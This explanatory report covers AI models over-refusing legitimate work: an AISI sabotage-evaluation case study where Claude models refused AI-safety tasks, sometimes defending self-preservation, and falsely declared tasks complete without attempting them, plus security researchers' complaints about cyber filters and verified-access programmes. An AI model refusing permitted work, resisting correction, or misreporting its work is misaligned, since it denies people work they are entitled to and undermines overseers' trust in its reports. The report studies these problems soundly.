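AISI ran into refusals while testing whether models would secretly sabotage research on AI safety. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was a research assistant inside a leading AI company, and had a second model play the user and simulate the results of the first model's actions. The tasks involved changing, improving or monitoring an AI model, for example by producing training data to make that model less inclined to preserve itself.

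Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused often. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The report plots the refusal rates but doesn't state them as numbers. The purpose of the research mattered most. The two Claude 4.5 models refused safety tasks far more often than ordinary ones, such as improving a model's mathematics. Whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself made no overall difference.

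In some cases, the model refused on the grounds that self-preservation, the behaviour the researchers wanted to remove, is sometimes valid. In others, it refused to help train itself, or to change a model already in use without human approval. A company might welcome that last refusal from an agent working alone, but it is less useful when a human researcher has just asked for the change.

In runs without a user, the two models often declared a task complete without attempting it. In some runs, they started work after two or three automatic reminders. A researcher who checked only whether the task had finished could miss this kind of refusal.

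The rates probably exaggerate the everyday problem, because Souly and colleagues chose the safety topics to provoke unusual behaviour. But they also met two refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text describing the test scenarios, and its stated reason was that the research involved deception. A researcher also wanted to edit transcripts so that models would say they were in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher wrote a file explaining why the work was important, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even then. An explanation can therefore help, unlike the signs of authorisation in Scale's study, but it does not work on every model.

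Later in April, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported almost no refusals from two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. AISI had expanded its scenarios between the two rounds, so the results are not exactly comparable, but the drop in refusals is large enough to suggest that developers can fix the problem.

### Complaints from security researchers

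When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team complained that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to poweredbyai.app's copy of TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* summarises a July TechCrunch report that AI companies' restrictions were hindering both network defenders and researchers who specialise in attacks. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *AI increasingly refuses to help with cybersecurity* (2026), gives more detail on the complaints. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Even researchers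 the companies had verified said the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

Hugging Face's responders could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to analyse the July break-in, because both companies limit what those models will do in cybersecurity, according to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). An open model helped with the defence instead (*When guardrails go wrong*). OpenAI had run the attacking agents without the cyber filters that the responders faced.

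OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company's filters "can also block legitimate defensive work". Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns even approved users to expect some mistaken refusals while the company refines its safeguards. Both companies respond mainly by loosening the safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked.

### Why an accurate filter still blocks so many people

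A reasonably accurate filter does not solve the problem on its own, because attackers are rare. As an invented example, suppose a model receives 100,000 cybersecurity requests a day, 100 of them from attackers, and the filter blocks 95 per cent of the attackers' requests and only 1 per cent of everyone else's. Each day it would block 95 requests from attackers and 999 from other people.

| | Requests | Blocked | Answered |
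|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Legitimate users | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 | 98,906 |

About 91 per cent of the blocked requests are legitimate, even though the filter lets through 99 per cent of legitimate requests. If the false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, the highest in the small filter test that the US Copyright Office examined, 98 per cent of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

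At a false-alarm rate of one per cent, a defender who sends 100 requests while investigating an intrusion has a 63 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked at least once (1 − 0.99^100), if each request carries the same independent risk. In practice, false alarms are likely to be more common in work that resembles an attack, so someone who analyses malware will probably be wrongly blocked more often than someone who reads logs.

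### Verified access

A claim of permission in a prompt is weak evidence, because anyone can type it. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) proposes that authorisation come from the system around the model instead. Verified access works roughly this way, with the company checking a person or organisation in advance and then changing the safeguards on that account.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
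|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models without the cyber filters |
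| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Models trained for cyber work, which refuse less |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details and confirm that they use certain security controls, such as replacing their access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, the controls include background checks, and an in-house team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also provide evidence of competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access.

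OpenAI describes its checks more briefly as identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations. Since September it has required individual members to use hardware security keys. It also encourages members to turn on a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run. This review could stop an honest, verified user's agent from attacking the wrong target, which identity checks can't do.

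To monitor what members do, Anthropic requires data retention unless an organisation already has an exemption. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time. It forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

The lower tiers unlock less than people may expect from their names. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack exercises, with five attempts at each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Anthropic may have intended most of those blocks, since the exercises were attacks.

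OpenAI's figures show that switching off the filters alone made almost no difference, because the model itself was still trained to refuse. On a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login check, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with the filters on and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue, which removes them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent. This difference is why AISI asks developers to provide a "helpful only" model as well as to switch off the filters.

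### Who is left out

Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, even if their work consists of authorised attacks. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential has to be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Firms need separate approval to use the programme for clients. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

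Both programmes are for people who secure software and networks. People testing how dangerous the model is may qualify, but neither programme was designed for them. Anthropic's programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so it doesn't help a researcher testing the biology filters.

Other people qualify but object to the terms. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic says that nobody needs verification to patch known issues, so the block looks like a false alarm. The engineer objected to having to hand over a passport, wait days and give up any exemption from data retention to fix the problem.

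Some firms need too much secrecy to use a cloud service, even if its filters would allow their work. According to InternetUA, Paolo Stagno, technology chief of Crowdfense, said the company looks for flaws and develops exploits on its own computers so that the material never leaves them. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made the second slower. Even two days is slow for an organisation under attack, as Hugging Face was in July. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, who says Daybreak Blue "fixes the gap" that Hugging Face's responders faced. It helps only organisations that have joined before they need it. The companies could add an emergency route that gives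 a victim limited, closely monitored access within an hour and completes the checks afterwards.

### What the filters prevent

Filters are meant to prevent serious harm. Zorz reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardened practice network by themselves. Anyone who could use such models without restrictions could carry out capable attacks.

In the invented example, the filter stops 95 malicious requests a day and wrongly blocks 999 legitimate ones, or between ten and eleven for each malicious request stopped. The filter is worth having if the average malicious request would do more than about eleven times as much harm as the average wrongful block. That seems likely when a malicious request would lead to a working attack on a hospital and a wrongful block delays a defender by only a few minutes. It is less clear during an incident, when a blocked defender may lose a network.

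The balance also depends on whether blocked attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If half of them can, the filter prevents only about 48 malicious requests, and the number of wrongful blocks per prevented request doubles to about 21. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks attackers can easily switch, because open models are only a few months behind closed ones, attackers can strip out the open models' safety training, and they have little reason to use a service that monitors them. Saxe would make strong cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

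Even a lead of a few months helps if defenders use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good models. This justifies strict filters for the public only if defenders can get past them quickly. Otherwise the filters hold back both sides, and defenders lose their lead.

False alarms can also drive legitimate users away from monitored services. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies towards open models they run themselves. InternetUA reports that Chris Thompson, head of the security firm RemoteThreat, believes the restrictions steer law-abiding researchers to Chinese open models. Once users leave, the AI company can no longer see how they use a model or learn from its mistakes.

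Verified access improves the trade-off. Suppose that in the example, verified users send 80 per cent of the legitimate requests and skip the filter, but an impostor also gets verified and sends five of the 100 malicious ones. Wrongful blocks fall by about 800 a day, from 999 to about 200, while the malicious requests that get an answer rise from five to about ten. The company also has a name and a record of activity for the impostor's account, which it may not have for an ordinary one.

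It is hard to judge whether the real programmes do this well, because neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's programme page gives a false-alarm rate. The companies could estimate one by having specialists review a random sample of blocked requests each month. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises customers to keep count of refusals. This would at least show them how much work they are losing, but only the AI companies can count the attackers.
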